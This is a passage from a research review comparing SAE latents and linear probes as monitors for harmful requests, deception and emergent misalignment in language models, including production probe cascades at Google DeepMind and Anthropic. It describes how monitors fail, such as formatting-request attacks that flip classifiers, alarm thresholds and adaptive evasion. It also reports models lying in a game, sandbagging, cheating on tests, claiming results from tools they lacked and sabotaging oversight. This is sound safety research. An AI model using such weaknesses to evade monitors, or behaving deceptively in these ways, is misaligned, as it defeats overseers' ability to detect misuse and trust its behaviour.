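Max-pooling suits latents because a latent's maximum shows whether its feature appears strongly anywhere in the text. Bricken and colleagues also pooled the model's activations by taking the maximum of each entry across tokens. But single entries rarely have a meaning by themselves, and their maxima come from different tokens, so the pooled vector may not resemble any activation the model computed. Kantamneni and colleagues found that pooling activations this way works poorly, so it is a weak baseline.

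They built a stronger one with two learned directions, q to decide which tokens matter and v to detect the concept. For a text with activations x₁, …, x_T, its score is

a₁(x₁ · v) + … + a_T(x_T · v)

The weights aₜ are proportional to exp(xₜ · q) and add up to 1, so a token whose xₜ points strongly along q dominates the score. On a random selection of tasks, SAE classifiers that read only the last token beat the baselines 2.2% of the time. Pooling the latents raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the learned weights. More than half of the apparent benefit of SAEs therefore came from reading more than one token.

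Three other differences probably contribute:

- Bricken and colleagues studied one subject, which may be among the minority of tasks where SAEs do well.
- Their SAEs had seen a lot of biology text. General-purpose SAEs may lack latents for the relevant distinctions, and the DeepMind team's gain from chat data points the same way.
- Pooling barely helped on Gemma 2 9B. Smith and colleagues think that the model had already gathered the evidence of harm at the marker that ends the user's turn, so a detector could find it in one place.

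The results on translated text are harder to reconcile. A classifier that uses many latents can still succeed when an English-only latent does not activate, and a dictionary trained heavily on one subject may have latents that work across languages. But Bricken and colleagues did not try a probe with learned token weights, so the 0.06 lead could partly reflect a weak baseline.

### A fixed threshold and a changed prompt

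All of these results use AUROC, which does not depend on the choice of threshold. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one linear classifier on SAE latents from Gemma 3 4B and another on latents from Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,200 prompts, half of them harmful. They set each threshold so that the classifier flagged at most 5% of harmless validation prompts, and then changed the prompts.

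They then changed 300 test prompts in six ways that kept the request the same. Four added context or a wrapper, such as an irrelevant sentence or a label in front of the request. The other two made small edits to punctuation or wording.

| Measure | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Latents used by the classifier | 415 | 862 |
| Original prompts: AUROC | 0.941 | 0.919 |
| Original prompts: harmful ones missed | 23.3% | 33.3% |
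| Original prompts: false alarms on harmless ones | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| Changed prompts: AUROC | 0.926–0.938 | 0.906–0.923 |
| Changed prompts: decisions that differ from the original | 4.2–8.0% | 5.5–9.5% |

The classifiers were poor alarms even on unmodified prompts. False alarms exceeded the 5% target, but chance could explain the excess. With about 150 harmless test prompts, a measured rate of 7.3% is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 13%. The threshold depended on only the seven or so highest-scoring harmless validation prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 were harmful, the Gemma classifier would raise about 9,500 false alarms for every true one.

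The changed decisions include corrections as well as new errors, so the last row of the table is not an error rate. After retraining with 6,000 changed prompts, the classifiers missed an average of about 20% of harmful prompts on Gemma and 24% on Llama across the six kinds of change. These rates are lower than the original miss rates, but a classifier can also miss fewer harmful prompts by flagging more prompts overall, including harmless ones.

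To find out why decisions change, Mei and Ma measured each prompt's margin. Write s for the classifier's score and t for its threshold, and let y be 1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The margin is

m = y(s − t)

It is positive when the decision is correct. Because the score is a weighted sum of latents, any change in the score is exactly the sum of the latents' contributions, where each contribution is the latent's weight times the change in that latent.

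Suppose a harmful prompt scores 1.3 against a threshold of 1.0, a margin of 0.3. A new wrapper lowers one latent with weight 0.5 by 1.2 and raises another with weight 0.8 by 0.2. These changes add −0.60 and +0.16 to the score, so the margin falls to −0.14 and the alarm misses the prompt. Returning the first latent to its old value would raise the margin to 0.46. A third latent that the wrapper left unchanged would contribute nothing to the drop, even if its weight were 5.

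This is why picking the latents with the largest weights is a poor way to find the cause. Mei and Ma instead picked up to 20 latents per prompt that changed a lot and moved in the same direction on at least four of five variants. On new variants, each of these contributed about twice as much to the change in score as the latents with the largest weights. Restoring their original values reversed about 72% of the errors on changed prompts.

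Errors depended on the net contribution of the changes in latents and on the prompt's original margin. Large changes alone were not enough to cause an error, since their contributions can cancel or push the score further from the threshold. Among prompts that the classifier had judged correctly, the original margin predicted repeated failures with an AUROC of 0.863 on Gemma and 0.901 on Llama. Subtracting from that margin the net amount lost through the selected latents raised the AUROC to 0.935 and 0.958. The calculation requires the correct label and an unaltered version of the prompt, so a developer can use it to test an alarm but not to correct its errors during operation.

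The analysis also explains how AUROC can stay high while decisions change. On Gemma, added context and wrappers lowered the margin of harmless prompts by 0.34 and raised that of harmful ones by 0.37, compared with small edits. Both changes mean higher scores. When all scores rise by about the same amount, the ranking stays nearly the same, but the old threshold is too low and false alarms increase. Calibrating the threshold on prompts with the same wrappers would correct that part of the problem.

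Both classifiers use SAE latents as input, so the experiment can't show whether a linear probe on activations would have been more consistent. But it extends the paraphrase tests on single latents by showing that a classifier with hundreds of latents can also change its decision when the request stays the same.

### The case for features

In Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, SAEs brought no gain on average, even with as few as two training examples, although they train without labels and so should have an advantage when dangerous examples are scarce. The better arguments for using SAE features are about what a developer can learn by inspecting them.

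The DeepMind team inspected the latents that best separated its two training datasets and found one that responded to question marks. The harmless data contained questions, whereas the harmful data consisted only of instructions, so a detector could have scored well by relying on punctuation. The researchers removed this and similar differences before training their probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the dense probe's near-perfect score on shifted data by helping to clean the training data, although the dense probe outperformed it.

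Bricken and colleagues found a latent for academic formatting instructions that their classifier treated as a sign of harmlessness. They took 300 harmful prompts and added three formatting requests to each, one at a time, such as a request for an abstract or a word count. The classifier on latents and the linear probe on activations both labeled almost all of the 900 resulting prompts harmless, so inspecting latents had exposed a weakness in both. Similar attacks based on the most important entries of the activation vector were far less effective.

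They also trained a small decision tree on latents. It was less accurate than a linear classifier, but a simplified version needed only three latents, including one for dangerous pathogens, so a person could follow each decision.

Latents can reveal wrong labels too. In a well-known grammar dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences, many of which were labelled grammatical. When a panel of three language models relabelled a sample of the sentences, 25% of the labels differed from the originals. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than a linear probe trained on the dataset. Its overall accuracy was about the same as the probe's, so it must have been less accurate on the correctly labelled sentences.

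A linear probe can also expose such flaws. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probes on a large body of text, and the text that activated them most revealed the same problems. In a post about the study, lead authors Subhash and Josh say the SAE tools still made the work considerably easier. They also doubt that the probe method would find an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most important, because a probe merges everything into one score.

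Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) generalize this pattern in *Position*. They argue that SAEs may be a poor way to act on concepts already specified, but a good way to discover concepts that nobody thought to specify. Detecting requests about weapons involves a known concept. When the relevant concepts are unknown, as in a study of which properties of headlines attract readers, an SAE can supply a long list of candidates, from which a researcher selects those that predict the outcome.

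An unreliable latent is a bigger problem for monitoring than for discovery. If a latent fires on only 60% of the texts that contain a concept, an alarm based on it misses the other 40%. A researcher who finds the same latent can describe the concept in words, label texts for it directly and test the idea on those labels, without relying on the latent any further. This suggests that a safety team could use an SAE to find an unexpected danger, collect labelled examples of it, and then train a linear probe as the alarm.

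Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important case, and they don't rule out that SAEs will improve there. Their argument also covers only false leads in discovery, which can be caught by checking each candidate concept, and not missed dangers. If a danger has no latent, or its latent doesn't activate, nothing prompts a check. For rare dangers, a miss is the more likely error, since SAEs recover frequent features much better than rare ones.

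### How much shrinkage and absorption explain

Shrinkage from an L1 penalty cannot explain the results on Gemma 2 9B, because Gemma Scope's SAEs penalize L0. The classifiers also give every latent its own weight, which cancels any shrinkage by a constant factor.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that shrinkage played a role in their own SAEs. They trained a classifier on what the SAE failed to reconstruct, and it worked about as well as one trained on the latents or the activations. If the penalty had made every reconstruction 10% too small, the remainder would contain a copy of every feature at a tenth of its strength, and a classifier could compensate with larger weights. They did not test this. Directions missing from the dictionary would also end up in the remainder, and the losses on Gemma 2 9B show that SAEs can lose useful information even without an L1 penalty.

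Pure absorption cannot explain the loss on reconstructions either, because it leaves them exact. But it could well explain part of the poor results for single latents, and it might contribute to the failure of 20-latent detectors on shifted data. A fitted detector can include the latents that absorb harmful intent in its training prompts, but nothing in its training would lead it to give weight to a latent that first becomes active on a new jailbreak. Missing directions would produce the same pattern, however. Heindrich and colleagues suspect feature splitting in their case but did not measure it.

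Kantamneni and colleagues' comparison of eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B is evidence that neither shrinkage nor absorption has a large effect on classifiers that combine latents. The designs ranged from early SAEs with an L1 penalty, which shrink activations, to Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption. Classifiers using 16 latents did slightly better with the newer designs, but the trend was not statistically significant. Dictionary size also made little difference, even though larger dictionaries have more absorption.

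*Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) helps separate the possible causes by comparing four average losses: the lowest possible with all relevant information, the lowest possible using only the chosen latents, the lowest possible with a restricted kind of rule on those latents, and the loss of the trained rule. Each step can raise the loss but not lower it. The first increase comes from missing information, the second from the restriction to simple rules, and the third from imperfect training.

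Li and Shen applied this to a system that decides whether a small language model should help, ask a question or refuse, based on whether each of two latents is on or off. Both latents were off for two requests, one for help arranging an accessible meeting and the other for fabricated documents. Helping was best for the first and refusing for the second, but the system had to treat them alike because it received only the two latents. The best common choice was to refuse both, with an average loss of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for the best separate choices. Across 96 cases from policy areas not used in training, missing information alone raised the average loss by about 0.11, an increase that no amount of training could have removed. Li and Shen deliberately used a very narrow input, so this figure is weak evidence about the loss from using a whole dictionary.

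No two of these studies isolate shrinkage or absorption in the same way. A direct comparison would test every detector on the same model, prompts and token positions, set each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate, one that a developer could accept, and then measure recall.

To measure how much shrinkage lowers recall, a researcher could take an L1 SAE, refit the strengths of the latents its encoder activated, and see how much recall improves. Refitting also corrects other encoder errors, so the researcher should run the same test on a TopK SAE as a control and attribute only the L1 SAE's extra improvement to shrinkage.

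For absorption, the researcher would collect harmful prompts that the dense probe catches but the main latent misses completely, and split them in half. On the first half, they would identify the latents that carry the probe's direction and add them to the alarm, weighted by their overlap with that direction. On the second half, which should include kinds of harm absent from the first, they would measure how many misses this repairs. As a control, they would add the same number of latents chosen for their overlap with a random direction. Any gap to the dense probe that remained after both repairs would have to come from something else, such as missing directions or a poor choice of latent.

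## Feature detectors on deception and misaligned behaviour

Deceptive model behaviour is harder to label than harmful requests. A false statement may be an honest mistake, and text about deception may not deceive anyone. A safety monitor should catch an intention to deceive, which Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. A model can act on this intention without saying anything false, by leaving things out.

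### Labelling a state of the model

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the test cases for deception detectors. They argue that many of the labels on these cases depend on guesses about the model's beliefs and goals.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice misleads her, but probably without representing what she will come to believe. The same may be true of the sleeper agents described earlier. To tell a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to vary the situation and check whether the model's behaviour changes with the listener's beliefs.

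Role-play is harder to rule out. In one prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK, the model plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own posture and tone of voice, as a fiction writer would. When the researchers asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. An actor speaking false lines isn't deceiving anyone, so a perfect detector of deceptive intent might correctly not flag an example that the benchmark counts as dishonest.

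A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Gemini was told in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. The statement "I am Qwen" is false in both cases, but it may not be a lie in the first, because the model may believe it.

Researchers could instead label statements that the model knows to be false, but they would still have to establish what it knows and decide how to label fiction. They could also use the model's written reasoning, which gives clear labels when it states a plan to deceive. But a detector tested only on such examples may be detecting the written plan, and it could fail on a model that doesn't write its plan down.

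### The Secret Agenda

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler to produce lies that are easy to identify. A prewritten transcript puts the model in the sixth round of an election as the secret leader of the Fascists. It wins immediately if the other players elect it president. Two players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them.

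All 38 models lied at least once, but at very different rates. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10 trials, and the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30.

The researchers then searched the automatic labels of a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents for words such as "deception" and "dishonesty". Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably.

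They also tried to control lying in Llama 3.3 70B by turning more than 100 latents up or down. Turning down a single deception-labelled latent, even all the way, never stopped the lying. Similar adjustments to a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the method worked for at least some concepts. Suppressing three latents together occasionally prevented lying but severely reduced coherence. Turning up a latent labelled "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise did not.

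The detection result is suggestive but imprecise. DeLeeuw and colleagues use the words "most" and "reliably" but report no activation rates, so readers cannot calculate recall. An appendix describes two of the supposedly inactive latents as "consistently flagged" but does not specify whether this refers to the keyword search or to activations. The researchers also do not report how often the secrecy latent fires on players who tell the truth. It may well do so, since everyone in the game has a secret role. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot support conclusions about spontaneous deception, because the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win.

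Their second experiment looks more favourable to SAEs. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared its latents when it made the trade with those when it refused. The two groups formed visibly separate clusters, but the labels record whether the model traded, not whether it deceived anyone. The latents that differed most included ones for trade-execution code, financial transactions and quantity fields in structured data. These would separate the two groups even if no latent tracked dishonesty. They also did not test a classifier on new prompts.

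### Explaining the silence

Mislabelling is the most likely explanation for the Gemma latents that did not activate. There is no reason to expect a latent named for its response to misinformation in news to activate when a player says "I am a Liberal", since that sentence reads the same whether it is true or false.

The labels may be too broad even as descriptions of text. The game's instructions mention deception several times, so a general latent for text about deception should fire there. The study does not specify which tokens it examined, but if the four latents did not fire on the instructions either, they must respond to something narrower than their labels suggest, or respond unreliably.

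Absorption would require a general latent that fires on other lies but not on these, and a more specific latent that carries the general latent's direction here. The secrecy latent could be the specific one, but nobody measured its overlap with a direction for lying or showed that the four inactive latents fire when a model lies in other settings.

The steering results do little to settle this. An absorbed latent still has the right decoder direction, so subtracting that direction from the activations should weaken the concept. But DeLeeuw and colleagues describe the lowest setting as suppressing a latent completely. If that means setting the latent to zero, the intervention would change nothing when the latent is already zero. The steered latents also came from Llama, not Gemma.

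The most serious possibility is that the model has no general feature for deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda point out that an internal detector can generalise only if something consistent happens inside the model whenever it deceives, and they expect simple kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms. They compare this to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks because its search finds them, although no component of the program represents a discovered attack. If deception works like that, no dictionary can contain a latent for it, and a linear probe will not find a general direction either.

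An experiment could separate these explanations. The model would play as a Liberal in some games and a Fascist in others, so that "I am a Liberal" is sometimes true. Some games would include a Fascist who admits its role, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting the assigned role alone. Researchers would train the probe on some versions of the game and test it on others with different themes.

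- If the probe fails on the new themes, there is probably no shared linear feature to find.
- If it succeeds but no latent carries its direction, the dictionary lacks the feature.
- If a latent that detects lies elsewhere is silent here while another carries the direction, absorption is the best explanation.
- If the latents named "deception" respond to the topic regardless of whether the speaker is lying, the labels are wrong.

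### Dense activations and latents on four kinds of lie

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) made a more controlled comparison by training the same kinds of probe on activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B and on the 131,072 latents of an SAE for that layer. The training data included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the test data came from Liars' Bench, a benchmark that varies what models lie about and why.

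The table gives AUROCs for ordinary logistic probes. For the last two columns, the researchers trained a new probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half. These probes use the activation after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in.

| Lie | Activations | Latents | Activations, trained on same test set | Latents, trained on same test set |
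|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, on instruction | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The latents kept about as much information as the activations, but neither helped the probes much on unfamiliar lies. The probes could use every latent, so the results do not show how well any single latent would work as a monitor.

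Moustafa and colleagues describe the two harm-pressure sets, in the last two rows, as the main exception, where latents improved some scores, but the exception is slight. On wrong answers, a probe that also uses products of pairs of inputs scored 0.52 with latents and 0.51 with activations. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the same probe caught 36% of lies with latents and 20% with activations, but its AUROC was lower with latents (0.48 against 0.54). The researchers used a fixed probability threshold of 0.5 and did not equalise false-alarm rates, so the higher recall may only mean that the probe flagged more responses, honest ones included. Averaged over all methods, the AUROCs were equal on wrong answers (0.51) and higher with activations on denials (0.46 against 0.42).

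Some probes ranked lies below honest answers. On Mistral Small 3.1, the logistic probe had an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.14 on denials of hazardous knowledge, depending on the layer. Reversing its output would give about 0.86, but a developer would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know to reverse it. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents these lies in the opposite way to direct fabrications, though they acknowledge that the gap between training and test data probably contributes. A simpler possibility is that a false "I don't know" resembles the cautious, honest answers in the training data.

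Inaccurate labels may also be part of the problem. On an earlier version of the hazardous questions, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong answer and then told the user it had done so to disrupt a harmful plan. These answers were hardly deceptive, since the model disclosed that they were wrong.

### Probes on new deceptions and strict thresholds

Probes can perform very well when the test data resemble their training data. In 2025, the safety organisation Apollo Research published one of the best-known results, by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. According to Moustafa and colleagues, a probe that read the model's state after a follow-up question about deception separated deceptive from control responses almost perfectly.

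Probes can also transfer poorly between Apollo's datasets. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe for Llama 3.1 8B on the role-playing dataset and tested it on three others. Its AUROC was 0.87 and 0.71 on two versions of an insider-trading scenario, and 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. Probes trained on each target dataset scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe had learned to weight the wrong directions.

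The researchers then had a language model read examples of text at both extremes of each direction, describe how they differed and rate how well that difference should generalise. Restricting the probe to the 19 top-rated directions raised its score from 0.71 to 0.88 on the harder insider-trading test, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging. Interpreting directions before using them can therefore help. That is also the main argument for SAE latents, but these directions came from principal component analysis, without an SAE.

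*AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, reports that a linear probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 but missed many deceptive runs at strict thresholds. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2% on neutral turns, and only 18.9% at a rate of 1%. It read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts written by Gemini. It therefore detected evidence of falsification in a text, and the result provides little evidence about whether it would detect GLM's own intention to deceive.

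### Latents that track emergent misalignment

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment is the strongest case for using SAE latents as warning signs. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad car advice, makes a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for latents that could explain it in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from the base model.

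Their method, called model diffing, compared the model before and after fine-tuning instead of starting from labels. They ran 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers through both versions, averaged each latent's activation over all tokens, and ranked the latents by how much their averages had risen. They then added the direction of each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model's activations to see which produced misaligned answers. This left ten latents, and subtracting their directions from the activations of misaligned models reduced the misalignment.

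The most effective latent was #10, numbered for having the tenth-largest rise. It fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on prompts that tell a chatbot to adopt an unrestrained persona. The researchers named it the "toxic persona". Several others respond to sarcasm. A keyword search for misalignment or deception, like the one in the Secret Agenda study, would probably have missed latents such as "sarcasm in fiction".

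The rise in latent #10 separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. When the researchers mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the latent rose once 5% of the data was bad, while misaligned answers appeared on the behavioural test only at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, although that model scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The model was, however, more willing to claim results from tools it did not have and to sabotage oversight.

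Diffing the cheating model also revealed a latent that activates on conversations in which one character deceives another. Adding its direction to GPT-4o made the model more likely to give false answers to questions that required tools it didn't have. A latent that responds to text about deception can thus also influence deceptive behaviour.

Wang and colleagues selected the latents using nine misaligned models, then included those models in the comparison that showed perfect separation. They used the same set of models to test whether a single prompt suffices. They did not set a threshold and then test it on new models. The cheating model and the data mixtures are better evidence because they were not used to rank the latents, but the researchers reported how much the latent rose, not how often an alarm with a fixed threshold would have been right.

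Latent #10 may also have missed some harmful behaviour. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave harmful answers to 7% of the test prompts, and some of those answers recommended suicide to people who had asked for ordinary advice. Fine-tuning it on harmless human-written data or on examples of cheating raised that share as much as threefold, but latent #10 was not very active in the models fine-tuned on human-written data. It seems to track one kind of misaligned character rather than harmful behaviour in general.

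The task was also easier than monitoring conversations. Each reading averaged thousands of latent values across many prompts, so the latent did not have to fire on any particular token. A developer also checks far fewer models than conversations, so false alarms are easier to investigate. Wang and colleagues add that they already knew which behaviour they were looking for, had prompts that elicited it, and compared models before and after a short period of training. When they sorted latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, but someone would have had to recognise them in that list.

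### Follow-ups in 2026

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models. They compared a copy of each model fine-tuned on harmful advice with a copy fine-tuned on good advice from the same field, which cancels out changes caused by the subject matter. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation rose, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity fell.

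However, most of the 200 latents that rose or fell the most had nothing obvious to do with alignment. Many tracked conversation structure or particular tokens. The size of a latent's rise also did not predict whether adding its direction would cause misalignment, so monitoring only the latents with the largest changes would mostly track formatting.

Reading descriptions of the latents helped the researchers find ones that induce misalignment. They picked about 30 candidates per model this way, and about a fifth of these induced misalignment. Randomly chosen latents from the same lists almost never did so in the three models where the researchers tried them. The most effective latent, a jailbreak persona in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. This supports a causal role for some latents but does not test whether they can serve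 as monitors.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested an alarm threshold in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They built directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, by contrasting activations under system prompts that encouraged or opposed each trait. During fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. A regression fitted to four datasets used these shifts to predict the share of misaligned answers, and the monitor raised an alarm when the predicted share exceeded 6%.

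On 468 saved versions of models trained on three other datasets, the monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous versions (1.8%) and flagged about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). It also outperformed a baseline that used SAE features. In 20 of 24 dangerous training runs, the alarm came no later than the misaligned behaviour.

The 468 versions came from only 36 training runs, so they are far from independent. The researchers tested the monitor on new datasets but not on new models, because they fitted a separate regression for each of the four models. To calibrate the monitor, a developer would first have to deliberately misalign copies of the model. In further tests on two larger models and with other training methods, the signal often persisted, but Nghiem and colleagues warn that the monitor may need recalibrating after such changes.

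## Which internal monitors developers use

Developers who monitor model internals in production mostly use probes on activations. Developers also use SAE latents in audits and in at least one product, but the two best-documented production systems, Google DeepMind's for Gemini and Anthropic's for Claude, don't rely on them. Anthropic also uses tools that translate activations into text, first in audits before release and, by December 2026, in production monitors.

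### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on a user's prompt to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. The paper's error rates come from test sets, not live traffic.

The main obstacle was the length of prompts. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 make up a harmful request and score 10 each, while the rest score −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. The attention probe from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, which learns how much weight to give each token, has a similar weakness. If it gives each harmful token 1,000 times the weight of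 a harmless one, the request accounts for 99% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 10% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the highest token score avoids this dilution but gives a long prompt many chances to raise a false alarm. One probe of this kind caught every very long harmful prompt but also flagged 44% of the very long harmless ones. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a probe that computes a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares it with two older probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers prompted to classify the same requests.

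| Test set | Linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Misses, short harmful prompts | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, very long harmful prompts | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
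| Misses, harmful conversations of several turns | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

All three probes were trained only on short prompts. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data cut its miss rate on very long prompts to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

The miss rates are partly a result of how the researchers set the thresholds, giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. Even so, if one prompt in 100,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would mean about 770 false alarms for every harmful prompt the probe caught, too many for it to block users by itself.

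Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade in which a probe classifies the clear cases and the uncertain ones go to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier.

### Anthropic's probes for Claude

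*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade at Anthropic that monitors whole exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model generates text.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token as it appears. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless question before one of them turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm for the shared opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave each position a weight in the loss proportional to

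exp(sₜ/τ)

where sₜ is the averaged score at token t and τ is a constant. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily. The averaging also means that one token with a freak score contributes only a sixteenth of it.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

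0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4, for example, give −0.7.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic tested the system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 5,500 escalations and 50 flags per 100,000 exchanges. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, at most one of those 50 flags is correct on average. The flag rate is an upper limit on the rate of false alarms, but it does not show how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

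In about 7,000 exchanges where testers had tried to obtain harmful information from a model, a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let a harmful answer through about 1.4% of the time. The probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 1.4% figure is the closest thing to a miss rate, but the share of harmful answers missed could be higher, because the model may have given no harmful answer in many of these exchanges. The probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

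Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining two language-model classifiers of different sizes. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than the two language-model classifiers' scores were with each other, which suggests that reading activations adds information as well as saving money.

An earlier Anthropic cascade with no probe cost about eight times as much to run as the newer system, though it refused slightly less production traffic (0.036% versus 0.05%). Neither company's safeguards fully prevent deliberate evasion. Kramár and colleagues report little improvement against attackers who adapt, and Anthropic's testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts.

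Anthropic also uses probes to detect when its models are misused for cyberattacks. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced these probes with the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The probes help the company's safeguards team detect misuse while the model generates a response. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues wrote that Anthropic might later block traffic in real time and that this would hinder some legitimate security research. They gave no error rates.

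Figures for later models describe whole safeguard systems, so they are not error rates for a probe. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) estimates that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says that a deliberately wide safety margin will keep blocking some harmless uses.

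### SAE latents in products and audits

The interpretability company Goodfire makes the best-known product that uses SAE latents, a detector of personal data. Personal data is much easier to detect than an intention to deceive, because a customer can usually see a name or phone number in the text and check whether the detector was right.

Bricken and colleagues' bioweapons classifiers had often worked better on latents than on activations, which gave Anthropic a reason to try latents for weapons monitoring. Yet its later system uses a linear probe, and Cunningham and colleagues cite the SAE work only as related research. At Google DeepMind, dense probes had done better in a detection test, and Kramár and colleagues compared only older probes, new probes and prompted language models.

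The computation needed to run a monitor is not a good explanation for the absence of latents from developers' monitors. An encoder with 131,072 latents needs about a billion operations per token on an activation with 4,096 entries. But a monitor that uses one latent from a JumpReLU SAE can compute that latent alone in about 8,000 operations, the same as a linear probe on one layer. A TopK SAE needs more computation because its selection step uses every latent's score. Training a dictionary for each model and checking its latents is the larger burden.

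Latents have been more useful in audits, where OpenAI's persona latents helped explain why some fine-tuned models had become malicious. Audits can also use other internal evidence. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his Google DeepMind team's change of direction, Neel Nanda cites Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, and it matters to auditors because a model that behaves well only during tests would pass them.

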